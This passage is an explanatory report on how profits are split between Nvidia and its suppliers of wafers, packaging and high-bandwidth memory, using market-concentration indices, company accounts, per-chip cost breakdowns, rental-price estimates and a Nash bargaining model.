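# How profits are shared between dominant AI chip vendors and their suppliers, and what that does to competition

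## What an accelerator is made of, who makes the parts, and what a rent is

An AI accelerator is a specialised chip for the large, repetitive arithmetic behind AI models. Each comes in one package with its own memory, and data centres hold thousands of them. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the world's accelerators. According to figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar it earns on these chips after paying for parts and manufacture. Nvidia owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips, three other companies make the memory, and these suppliers have few competitors. This raises the questions of how the companies split the profit, and whether the split, and the contracts behind it, make it hard for other chip designers to enter the market.

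### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B300 accelerator made up most of the company's chip sales by late 2025. As the vendor, Nvidia designs the chip and sends the design to TSMC. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, two of which go into each B300.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The memory makers ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor dies on a common base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

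Server assemblers such as Dell, Supermicro, Quanta and Foxconn then mount the packages on boards and install the boards in racks. A typical rack holds 72 accelerators, and Epoch AI cites prices of 3 to 4 million dollars for a rack of B300s. The buyers are mostly hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

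Some hyperscalers also design their own accelerators, known as custom chips. Google's is the TPU. Google decides the architecture and pays Broadcom, an American chip company, to do the physical design and place the orders with TSMC. The TPU therefore competes with the B300 for TSMC's manufacturing capacity and for the same kinds of memory and packaging, as do AMD's and Amazon's accelerators. The main exception is Huawei, which built a separate manufacturing chain after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

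### Why each step has so few firms

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three Bank of Italy economists, describes the main segments of the hardware industry as oligopolies with high margins and substantial barriers to entry. Its clearest case is fabrication. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and engineers have to tune the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work, which takes know-how that is hard to copy. A newcomer would also need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

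Memory must also pass qualification, in which a vendor tests whether the HBM works in its own accelerator before buying it in volume. In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce reported that even the market leader, SK Hynix, had trouble aligning the data signals in HBM4, the newest generation, and that this had delayed customers' approval. SK Hynix's volume production slipped to the third quarter, and the company switched some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026), a Korean news report. Samsung had begun shipping HBM4 in February. A company with no HBM on the market would presumably wait much longer for approval. Construction is slow as well. The market researcher Counterpoint expects the main new memory plants to start producing only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

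The evidence on packaging is thinner. TSMC does nearly all of it, likely in part because it already has the dies in its own plants and knows how they behave. Design needs no factory, so the obstacles are engineering talent and the software that customers have already written for Nvidia's chips. Assembly is the only step that many firms can do.

### How concentrated each step is

Economists usually measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Take each seller's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

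HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with a single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Because the index squares each firm's market share, a few large firms raise it far more than many small ones do.

HBM has only three sellers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the shares sum to 101 because of rounding). Squaring and adding the shares gives an index of 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913. American competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 2.6, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms.

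Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts every step of the chain on this scale, using 2025 market data as of July 2026.

| Step | Firms | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | 90% | 8,100 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia and rivals | 86% | not given |
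| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | several | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |

For accelerators, the leader's 86% share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 7,396 or higher. The table omits fabrication because Akimitsu gives only a country's share, Taiwan's 92% of leading-edge logic. The packaging figure needs some care because Akimitsu equates advanced packaging with CoWoS, TSMC's own process. A definition that included more of other firms' methods would give a lower number, though not a low one.

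The memory figure is 4,174 here and 3,913 above because the dates differ. Counterpoint's shares for the last quarter of 2025 were 57, 22 and 21 percent, and their squares add up to 4,174. The market has since become a little more even. 권 reports that the investment bank Bernstein, working from Korean export statistics, estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with 8.7 billion dollars of HBM revenue against 7.6 billion. But a change of leader does not give buyers a fourth supplier, and with three sellers the index cannot fall below 3,333, the score for three equal shares.

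A high score does not prove that a firm is exploiting anyone. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that the cause of the rise is what matters.

### Nvidia's share depends on what one counts

The 86% for accelerators depends on the counting method, and other reasonable methods give anything from 38% to 88%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public dataset, estimates how many accelerators each large designer has shipped, what buyers paid, and how much computing capacity the chips provide. It expresses capacity in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s.

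Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* comes with a January 2026 version of the data. Adding up that version's rows for the third quarter of 2025 gives the shares below. The right-hand half leaves out Google's and Amazon's custom chips, so only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei remain.

| Measure | Nvidia, all chips | HHI | Nvidia, without custom chips | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
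| Units | 38% | 2,800 | 77% | 6,200 |
| Computing capacity | 61% | 4,300 | 88% | 7,800 |
| Buyers' spending | 77% | 6,100 | 87% | 7,700 |

Nvidia's share looks small when measured in units, because Google and Amazon install large numbers of cheaper and mostly weaker chips. It looks large when measured in spending, partly because of Nvidia's own margin. In Epoch AI's estimates, a B300 costs its buyer about $43,000, while a TPU v7, with nearly the same capacity on paper, costs Google about $11,700, because Epoch AI values custom chips at the price the designer pays its supply partner. Per unit of capacity, the Nvidia chip costs more than three times as much. Citing Nvidia's revenue share and its margin as separate signs of market power therefore partly counts the same thing twice.

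Whether to count custom chips depends on the question. In 2025 a cloud company with no chip of its own could not buy TPUs for its own data centres, so the right-hand columns describe its options. Google and Amazon could respond to a higher Nvidia price by ordering more of their own chips, so the left-hand columns fit them better. Akimitsu's 86% is very close to the 87% for spending without custom chips, so the analysts behind it probably left them out. The distinction between custom chips and chips sold on the market is also starting to weaken, since Google began selling TPUs to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

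These numbers are rough. Most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two, and the group has least confidence in its Amazon figures. In March 2026 it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. If the cut falls evenly across quarters, Nvidia's 38% share of units for the quarter becomes roughly 42%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for about half of all units sold through the end of 2025 and over 66% of their capacity.

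Unit counts can also be misleading when comparing periods. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, barely more than the 780,000 in the January data for the same quarter of 2025. But the capacity shipped rose about 2.5-fold, from 0.8 million to 2 million H100-equivalents. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that capacity sold by all designers has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend held through 2026, Google's share of capacity stayed roughly the same, and Nvidia did not lose much ground to it.

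### Margins and rents

Market shares measure sales, so they don't show who profits. Working that out requires a few accounting terms, which are easiest to understand through an invented example.

A vendor sells an accelerator for $100. It pays its suppliers $25 for fabrication, memory and packaging. The remaining $75 is 75% of the price, so the vendor's **gross margin** is 75%. The vendor spends $15 of that $75 on research, sales staff and offices. The $60 left over is its operating profit, so its **operating margin** is 60%.

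Suppose the vendor's investors would accept $10 per chip as a normal return for the money and risk they put in. The vendor would then keep supplying at a price of $50, which covers $25 of parts, $15 of overheads and the $10 return. The other $50 it charges is **rent**, income above what is needed to keep a firm supplying. No company publishes its normal return, so anyone estimating a rent has to assume one.

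Of the $25 that goes to suppliers, say $10 goes to a memory maker. Its production costs are $3, including wear on the plant, and research and administration cost another $1, so its operating margin is 60%, the same as the vendor's. But a memory maker ties up much more capital per dollar of sales than the vendor does, so we assume its investors need $2 of the $10. Its rent is then $4, or 40% of its sales, compared with 50% for the vendor.

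If the memory maker doubles its price to $20 and the vendor cannot charge more than $100, the vendor's gross margin falls to 65% and its rent to $40. The memory maker's rent rises to $14. The two rents still add up to $54, and the customer pays the same price.

Rents have different causes. A **monopoly rent** exists because a firm faces little competition and can hold its price above cost, choosing to sell less than it could at a lower price. A **scarcity rent** exists because total supply cannot grow quickly. Even twenty memory makers in fierce competition would all earn one if their plants were running at full capacity and customers wanted more than they could make. New plants end a scarcity rent, but a monopoly rent can survive if the monopolist owns the new plants too.

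Memory appears to be scarce in 2026. In the third quarter, DRAM makers' revenue rose to close to 200 billion dollars, nearly five times that of a year earlier, while the quantity they shipped grew by only about 4%, so almost all of the increase came from higher prices. HBM revenue nearly doubled, and revenue from ordinary DRAM grew even faster, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网. The two markets are linked, as SK Hynix showed when it moved capacity from HBM4 to ordinary memory.

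The best evidence comes from CXMT, a Chinese company with 9% of the DRAM market and a gross margin of 89.5% that quarter (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). That margin is higher than Nvidia's. A firm that small cannot hold up the world price of memory by itself, so its margin points to a shortage, which CXMT lists among the causes of its results.

This does not rule out market power among the large sellers, though. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 88% of DRAM revenue in the same quarter, and they decide how fast most new plants are built. If they build cautiously, the price rises for everyone, and a small rival earns a high margin without any market power of its own. Plants take years to build, so part of the shortage would exist even if all three were building as fast as they could. We cannot tell from prices alone how much sooner the shortage would end with six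 large memory makers instead of three.

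## How to measure the profit and divide it along the chain

Nvidia publishes its profit every quarter, but no supplier publishes what it earns on Nvidia's orders. TSMC and the memory makers report results for everything they sell, to all their customers together. We therefore have to estimate the division, in four steps:

1. Read Nvidia's revenue, cost of revenue and operating income from its accounts. The cost of revenue limits what its suppliers can have received.
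2. Use the suppliers' own accounts and prices to estimate how much of that money was rent.
3. Check the answer on a single chip. List what Nvidia pays for each part, then subtract the maker's costs and a charge for its capital.
4. Find out whether each rent comes from market power or from a shortage.

### Nvidia's accounts

NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its gross margin was 74.8%, its operating expenses were $9.2 billion, and its operating income was $77.5 billion. The cost of revenue follows from the gross margin:

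115.8 × (1 − 0.748) = $29.2 billion

Most of this sum went to suppliers for fabrication, memory, packaging and boards, and a small part covered Nvidia's own costs, such as warranties. So the suppliers together received at most about $29 billion for the goods Nvidia sold that quarter, and their rent is some fraction of that amount. The limit also covers companies further up the chain, such as ASML. TSMC pays for ASML's machines out of the price of its wafers, so adding ASML's profit would count the same money twice.

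If f is the fraction of the $29.2 billion that was rent, then

Nvidia's share of the rent = Nvidia's rent ÷ (Nvidia's rent + f × 29.2)

Nvidia's rent is somewhat smaller than its operating income, because its investors need a normal return. The last column below allows $10 billion a quarter for that, which is a 10% yearly return on $400 billion of capital. This allowance is probably too high for a company with no chip plants.

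| Fraction of the $29.2 billion that is rent | Suppliers' rent | Nvidia's share | Nvidia's share after the $10 billion charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $7.3 billion | 91% | 90% |
| Half | $14.6 billion | 84% | 82% |
| Three quarters | $21.9 billion | 78% | 76% |

Even if the suppliers had no costs and all $29.2 billion were rent, Nvidia's share would still be 73% before the charge for capital. Its share is therefore large even with a poor estimate of supplier profits, though the exact figure depends on that estimate.

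A year earlier, Nvidia had revenue of $57.0 billion and a gross margin of 73.4%, so its cost of revenue was about $15.2 billion. That cost was 26.6 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 25.2 cents a year later. Yet the suppliers' share of the rent may have grown, because memory prices rose steeply in between and more of each payment was probably profit. If rent made up a quarter of the cost in 2025 and half in 2026, Nvidia's share of the rent fell from about 90% to 84% while its gross margin rose. We can't see a shift like that in Nvidia's accounts.

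### The suppliers' accounts

Suppliers' operating margins vary a great deal from year to year, especially in memory. SK Hynix had an operating margin of about 15% in 2022, an operating loss of about 24% of sales in 2023, and margins of about 35% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Over the four years, its operating profit was roughly 29% of sales. Micron also made a heavy loss in 2023. TSMC's margins were much steadier, between about 43% and 51% over the same period. A memory maker's margin in a boom year therefore overstates its rent, because profits from boom years also have to cover the losses in bad ones.

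Operating margins also leave out the capital each company uses, so two companies with the same margin can earn different rents. Return on capital, which is profit divided by the money invested, shows the difference. A company that keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales as profit has a return of 25% if it has invested $2 for each dollar of yearly sales, and 200% if it has invested 25 cents. The margins of a chip designer and a foundry are therefore not directly comparable.

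The accounts also mix AI with other business. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025 for their accelerators, and that Apple alone probably used more of the newest wafers than all four. TSMC's overall margin therefore comes mostly from phone and computer chips. HBM made up about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in late 2024. Samsung's figures are even harder to use because it reports its memory business and foundry in one division. Broadcom's AI profit comes largely from Google's TPU, so we count it in Google's supply chain rather than Nvidia's.

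Prices can help where the accounts can't. The investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, as Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Older estimates used about $16.60. If $16.60 was enough to cover the memory makers' costs and a normal return, everything above it is rent:

(53 − 16.60) ÷ 53 = 69%

This is a forecast, and the lower price is an analyst's assumption that no memory maker has confirmed. HBM4 may also cost more to make than the older estimates assumed. But the method needs no cost data from the suppliers.

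We assume that half of Nvidia's $29.2 billion cost of revenue in the October 2026 quarter went to memory makers, and that 50% to 70% of that half was rent. We assume that the other half went to TSMC, board makers and others, and that 15% to 25% of it was rent. Between 33% and 48% of the total cost would then be rent, and Nvidia's share of the rent would be between 83% and 89%, depending on the charge for capital. Our assumed fractions would have to be far off to bring Nvidia's share below three quarters.

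### One Blackwell chip

The newest cost breakdown that separates logic, memory and packaging is for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts memory at $2,900, advanced packaging at $1,100, losses from failed packages at about $1,000, and the two logic dies at $900. The remaining $500 or so of the $6,400 covers the circuit board, power parts and final testing.

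Epoch AI calculated these figures differently for each part. For memory, it multiplied 192 gigabytes by about $15 per gigabyte. For logic, it started from a wafer price of $17,000 and assumed that about 60% of the large dies work. TSMC publishes no price for packaging, so Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue and divided it by the number of Blackwell chips.

The losses arise because a failed package ruins the dies and memory inside it. If a fraction y of the packages work, the cost of each good chip includes 1/y sets of parts. A loss of $1,000 on $3,800 of parts means about 79% of packages worked. Epoch AI is unsure of the loss and gives a range of $420 to $1,700.

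Nvidia bears the loss, but the suppliers have still sold the ruined parts. We divide the loss in proportion, with about $760 going to the memory makers and $240 to TSMC. The table then subtracts the suppliers' costs. We assume that operating costs take 45% of a memory maker's price and 55% of TSMC's, and that both need 15% for their investors.

| Part | Nvidia pays | Supplier's operating costs | Charge for capital | Rent |
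|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $3,660 | $1,650 | $550 | $1,460 |
| Logic and packaging (TSMC) | $2,240 | $1,230 | $340 | $670 |
| Board, power parts, testing | $500 | $450 | $20 | $30 |
| Total | $6,400 | $3,330 | $910 | $2,160 |

A B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. At $30,000, Nvidia has $23,600 left after paying for the parts. We subtract 10% of the price for research and other operating expenses, which is about what Nvidia spent on them in late 2025, and 5% for its investors. That leaves Nvidia with $19,100 in rent, or 90% of the combined rent. At $40,000, its share is 93%. If 70% of what the memory makers receive were rent, instead of the 40% assumed here, Nvidia's share at $30,000 would still be about 85%.

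Nvidia's share is higher when calculated for the chip alone than from the company's accounts. Epoch AI's figures imply a gross margin of about 80% on a Blackwell chip, while the company's overall margin was about 73%. This is because, as Epoch AI points out, Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside boards and trays, and the other components in them probably earn lower margins.

The pattern across the industry is similar to that for the B200. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the four large American accelerator designers spent $52.1 billion on parts in 2025, of which $31.5 billion went on HBM, $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging, $7.0 billion on logic and $5.3 billion on the rest. So the memory makers received about twice as much as TSMC. Memory's share of the total rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI gives a range for the later figure of 60% to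 67% if only the memory estimate is wrong, and 54% to 73% if all the estimates are wrong in the directions that change the share most.

### Rubin, and three different memory shares

Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in the October quarter. Published figures for memory's share of its cost range from 25% to 62%, mostly because they are percentages of different totals.

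The highest figure for memory's share of Nvidia's own costs is 62%, from *NVIDIA Vera Rubin成本拆解曝光 記憶體佔62%、SOCAMM2成本更勝HBM4* (2026) in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*, on the news site Digital Citizen, gives the same percentage with dollar amounts. It puts the cost of a Superchip, which combines two Rubin accelerators with one Vera processor, at $38,902, including $24,297 of memory. The HBM4 costs $4,943 per accelerator. The other $19,355 is for SOCAMM2, removable modules of low-power DRAM (LPDDR5X) that serve the Vera processor. Digital Citizen doesn't name the estimator, and it gives no separate figures for logic and packaging, so we can't repeat the B200 calculation for Rubin.

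The total also seems to be wrong. The two memory costs add up to $24,298, but this counts the HBM4 for only one accelerator, and a Superchip has two. The table corrects this and then adds two changes that came up during the summer. *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the broker GF Securities expects Nvidia to halve the SOCAMM memory. Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $53 per gigabyte.

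| Cost of one Superchip | Memory | Everything else | Total | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $24,300 | $14,600 | $38,900 | 62% |
| With HBM4 for both accelerators | $29,200 | $14,600 | $43,800 | 67% |
| Also with half the SOCAMM memory | $19,600 | $14,600 | $34,200 | 57% |
| Also with HBM4 at $53 per gigabyte | $40,200 | $14,600 | $54,800 | 73% |

If the $14,600 for everything else also counts only one accelerator, the memory shares are too high. The last row shows how much money depends on the price of HBM. Raising it from the older price to $53 adds about $10,300 per accelerator, almost all of it rent for the memory makers unless HBM4 has become more expensive to produce.

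The lower percentages measure memory against what customers pay. Tom's Hardware reported that Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, estimated that a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators would cost a large cloud company $7.8 million, with memory at about 25%. The bank put the price of each accelerator at $55,000. Many reports called the estimate a bill of materials, which normally means the manufacturer's cost, but PC Gamer warned that the figures are what cloud companies pay and that Nvidia's own costs are probably much lower.

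A second mix-up involves GF Securities' estimate that memory makes up 29% of system cost. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) describes $2.1 million as the cost of the whole system. But GF Securities put the LPDDR5X alone at $1.2 million, or 57% of that, so the $2.1 million is probably the total cost of memory. Dividing it by 0.29 gives a system cost of $7.2 million, close to Morgan Stanley's price for a rack, so the 29% also appears to be a share of what the customer pays.

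These customer prices show that Nvidia earns a profit on memory too. GF Securities' $586,000 for the reduced 28 terabytes of LPDDR5X comes to about $21 per gigabyte, and the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia pays about $10. SemiAnalysis's article *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) argues that Nvidia can reasonably charge a 60% gross margin on these modules, which would mean a price of $25 per gigabyte. In the previous generation, the same memory sat on the board, and Nvidia applied its usual margin of about 75%.

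When the memory makers raise their prices, Nvidia's profit can rise as well. A vendor that keeps its gross margin at 75% adds $4 to its price for each extra dollar of cost, and one that keeps it at 60% adds $2.50. Bernstein's figures suggest a smaller markup on HBM. The higher HBM4 price adds about $755,000 to the cost of a rack, and Bernstein's rack price is $1.3 million above Morgan Stanley's, or about $1.70 for each extra dollar of cost. At that markup, Nvidia earns more profit per rack than before, though its percentage margin falls.

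### Mistakes that change the answer

To divide the rent along the chain we need sums of money, and gross margin is only a percentage. People often quote it as if it were rent. This is roughly right for Nvidia, whose gross profit was $86.7 billion and operating income $77.5 billion, but it can be very misleading for other companies. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has a higher gross margin than Nvidia, but earns it on a much smaller business.

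The chips that Nvidia sold in October 2026 came out of research from earlier years, when the company spent less. Its operating expenses were $9.2 billion, up from $5.8 billion a year earlier. Using the older figure would raise Nvidia's profit by $3.4 billion but its share of the rent by less than one percentage point. The correction matters more for a smaller vendor like AMD, which spreads its research over fewer chips.

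Nvidia's adjusted results, which it publishes beside the official ones, now include the cost of paying staff in shares, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Adjusted profits from older reports are therefore not comparable with new ones. The figures here are the official ones, which have always included that cost. Blackwood also notes that about $8.2 billion of the quarter's revenue, or 7%, came from outside data centres, so the company-wide figures are close to the AI figures.

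Timing has a larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that the memory and packaging for a chip go into production about eight weeks before Nvidia sells the chip, and that TSMC finishes the logic about ten weeks before. Roughly two thirds of the memory that suppliers deliver in one quarter therefore ends up in chips that Nvidia sells in the next. Nvidia's cost of revenue rose 21% between the July and October quarters. At that rate the suppliers' deliveries in a quarter are about 14% larger than the cost of the goods that Nvidia sells in it:

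1/3 + 2/3 × 1.21 = 1.14

Comparing supplier profits with Nvidia's profits from the same quarter overstates the suppliers' share while the market is growing, and would understate it if sales fell.

Unsold stock causes a similar problem. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at cost. The suppliers had already booked their profit on those parts, while Nvidia had earned nothing on them yet and sometimes never does. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of them, which Epoch AI estimates was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. The suppliers kept their rent on those chips, and Nvidia took the loss. Nvidia has also committed to buying parts in future, which exposes it to more such losses. Part of its profit compensates it for that risk, and we can't see how large that part is.

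### Monopoly rent or scarcity rent

To separate monopoly rent from scarcity rent, it helps to know whether the seller uses all its capacity and whether its customers can buy as much as they want at the going price. Suppose a plant can make 100 units at a cost of $10 each, and the number that buyers want depends on the price.

| Price | Units buyers want | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 140 | 100 | $1,000 |
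| $30 | 100 | 100 | $2,000 |
| $40 | 70 | 70 | $2,100 |

A price of $30 clears the market, since the plant is full and every buyer willing to pay that price gets a unit. The $20 profit per unit is scarcity rent. At $40, the owner leaves 30 units of capacity idle and earns slightly more, and the extra profit is monopoly rent. At $20, the plant is full but 40 units of demand go unmet, so the owner is rationing, and the buyers who get a unit keep $10 that the owner could have collected.

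The evidence on capacity and rationing covers most of the chain:

| Seller | Is capacity full? | Can buyers get what they want? |
|---|---|---|
| HBM makers | Four AI designers took 97% of supply in late 2025 | No; Nvidia is testing designs with less HBM |
| LPDDR5X makers | DRAM plants ran above 90% in spring 2026 | No; TrendForce expects Nvidia to get about 60% of what it wants |
| TSMC, 3-nanometre wafers | Above 100% expected in late 2026 | Probably not, at stable prices |
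| TSMC, CoWoS packaging | Four AI designers took 84% in late 2025 | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Owns no plants | Probably not |

Memory looks both scarce and rationed. TrendForce expects Nvidia to receive only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it wants. Li (2026) reports in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that Nvidia is testing versions of Rubin Ultra, a later model, with much less HBM. If Nvidia could get the memory by paying more, it would not have to redesign its best product.

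But price also plays a part. According to GF Securities, Nvidia wants memory to be about 20% of the cost of a system, and it is cutting SOCAMM because the figure had reached 29%. Buyers respond to a high price this way in a market that clears. Both explanations can be true for LPDDR5X, and we don't know which matters more. Epoch AI's 97% for HBM is also inexact, because it depends on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025.

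The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024, 99% in early 2025, and about 84% after TSMC expanded its plants. These figures aren't enough to conclude that TSMC was holding packaging back. Spare capacity at an unchanged price would point to monopoly rent, but Epoch AI warns that the remaining 16% includes other customers and errors in its own estimates, and it doesn't report the price.

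We have better evidence for 3-nanometre wafers, and it suggests that TSMC is not charging monopoly prices. SemiAnalysis expected demand to exceed TSMC's capacity in the second half of 2026, but still saw fairly stable prices, which it calls a strategic error by TSMC. In terms of the example, TSMC is selling at $20 when it could charge $30, and its customers keep the difference.

Nvidia is harder to classify, since it has no plants to leave idle. If several vendors sold equally good accelerators, chips would still be scarce, because memory and wafers limit how many anyone can build. The vendors would then bid against each other for those inputs until most of the scarcity rent had passed to the memory makers and TSMC. But Nvidia keeps between 80% and 90% of the rent. So either its products have no close substitute, which gives it market power, or its suppliers charge it less than the market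 would bear. Probably both are true. We can't tell from the accounts how much of the $77.5 billion comes from each.

Nvidia's pricing of network switches is one clear sign of market power outside the accelerator itself. SemiAnalysis surveyed cloud companies and found that one Nvidia switch could cost a small cloud company twice what it costs a hyperscaler. Charging two prices for the same switch requires some control over the market, because a shortage alone would raise the price for everyone. Networking is a small part of the total bill, though, so 94% higher networking costs add only about 10% to the cost of a whole cluster.

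### How much Nvidia leaves to others

If Nvidia also rations its customers, part of the economic rent goes to neither Nvidia nor its suppliers. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis tried to measure that part using the hourly rental price of a Rubin accelerator. Its calculation has a floor and a ceiling.

The floor is the cost-based price. SemiAnalysis started from what a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out accelerators, would pay for a Rubin system. It then calculated that the neocloud would have to charge $4.92 per accelerator per hour to get a yearly return of 15.6% over five years, the same as on a typical system of the previous generation (the GB300).

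The ceiling is the value-based price. A GB300 rented for about $0.70 an hour for each petaflop, meaning a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Someone renting a Rubin accelerator with about 17.5 petaflops should be willing to pay up to the same rate:

0.70 × 17.5 = $12.25 per hour

At any higher price, the customer would be better off renting GB300s. Since computing normally gets cheaper with each generation, SemiAnalysis also calculated a more cautious price of $9.63, a little below the past trend.

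| Rent per accelerator-hour | Rent per petaflop-hour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $4.92 | $0.28 | The neocloud earns its usual 15.6% |
| $8.00 | $0.46 | The neocloud earns 38% a year |
| $9.63 | $0.55 | Slightly cheaper than the past trend |
| $12.25 | $0.70 | Same rate as the previous generation |

The two higher prices exceed the cost-based price of $4.92 an hour by $4.71 and $7.33. The cost-based price already includes Nvidia's full profit, because the neocloud treats Nvidia's price as a cost. So the gap is rent on top of what Nvidia and its suppliers collect. SemiAnalysis concludes that Nvidia could raise its server prices by about 40% and customers would still get computing at below-trend prices. If costs didn't change, that increase would raise Nvidia's gross margin on these systems from about 75% to 82%.

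Other prices from the same period also suggest that Nvidia was charging less than the market would bear. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 40% on one-year contracts between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, while Nvidia's prices for new systems hardly moved. Rents for old chips don't normally rise, and the extra money went to the chips' owners. SemiAnalysis thinks AI companies such as Anthropic gained most, and estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in a few months.

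These estimates come from one firm, SemiAnalysis, which made them before Rubin was on sale and before it had tested a system. The ceiling is less reliable than the floor because it is based on the rent of a GB300 during a shortage, which would fall if Rubin systems arrived in large numbers. It also depends on the chips' rated speeds, although memory and software often decide how much useful work they do. The floor depends on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the system price. Bernstein's later figure of $9.1 million for a rack, against $7.8 million from Morgan Stanley, would raise the floor and narrow the gap.

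Nvidia's latest results are a first check on whether it has started to charge for the full value of its systems. If it had, its gross margin should have risen, but it fell from 75.0% to 74.8% in the October quarter, the first with Rubin sales. Rubin was only part of the quarter's sales and memory was getting more expensive, so the fall is consistent with a modest price increase but not with one of 40% across its products.

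## How bargaining power explains the division

Nvidia needs both memory and TSMC to build an accelerator. In 2025 and 2026 the memory makers raised their prices several-fold, while TSMC, which has fewer competitors than they do, hardly changed its prices. The number of sellers therefore doesn't determine how the profits are divided. Economists usually explain the split by asking what each firm would earn if the deal fell through.

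### One vendor and one supplier

The mathematician John Nash published the standard model in 1950. Two firms that work together earn a joint surplus, which is the price of the finished product minus everything it costs to make. Each firm also has an outside option, the amount it would earn with no deal. Nash set out a few conditions for a reasonable agreement, for example that the firms leave no money unclaimed and that two firms in identical positions get equal shares. He proved that only one division meets all the conditions. Later economists added a bargaining weight for each side:

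supplier's gain = its outside option + its weight × (joint surplus − both outside options)

The supplier's bargaining weight is a number between 0 and 1 that covers everything that helps it negotiate, such as patience, apart from its outside option (what it would earn without a deal). The vendor's weight is 1 minus the supplier's. Each side first receives the value of its outside option, and the two then split the remaining profit in proportion to their weights.

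Here is an invented case. An accelerator sells for $40,000 and costs $7,000 to make, so the joint surplus is $33,000. Without a deal, the vendor could earn $12,000 by selling a weaker chip, and the memory maker could earn $5,000 by using the same wafers for ordinary memory. With equal weights the memory maker gets

5,000 + ½ × (33,000 − 5,000 − 12,000) = $13,000

and the vendor gets the other $20,000. Now suppose the price of ordinary memory rises and lifts the memory maker's outside option to $11,000:

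11,000 + ½ × (33,000 − 11,000 − 12,000) = $16,000

The vendor now gets $17,000, although its chip sells for the same price and costs the same to make. If the two sides have equal bargaining weights, the supplier gains 50 cents for each extra dollar its own outside option is worth and loses 50 cents for each extra dollar the vendor's is worth.

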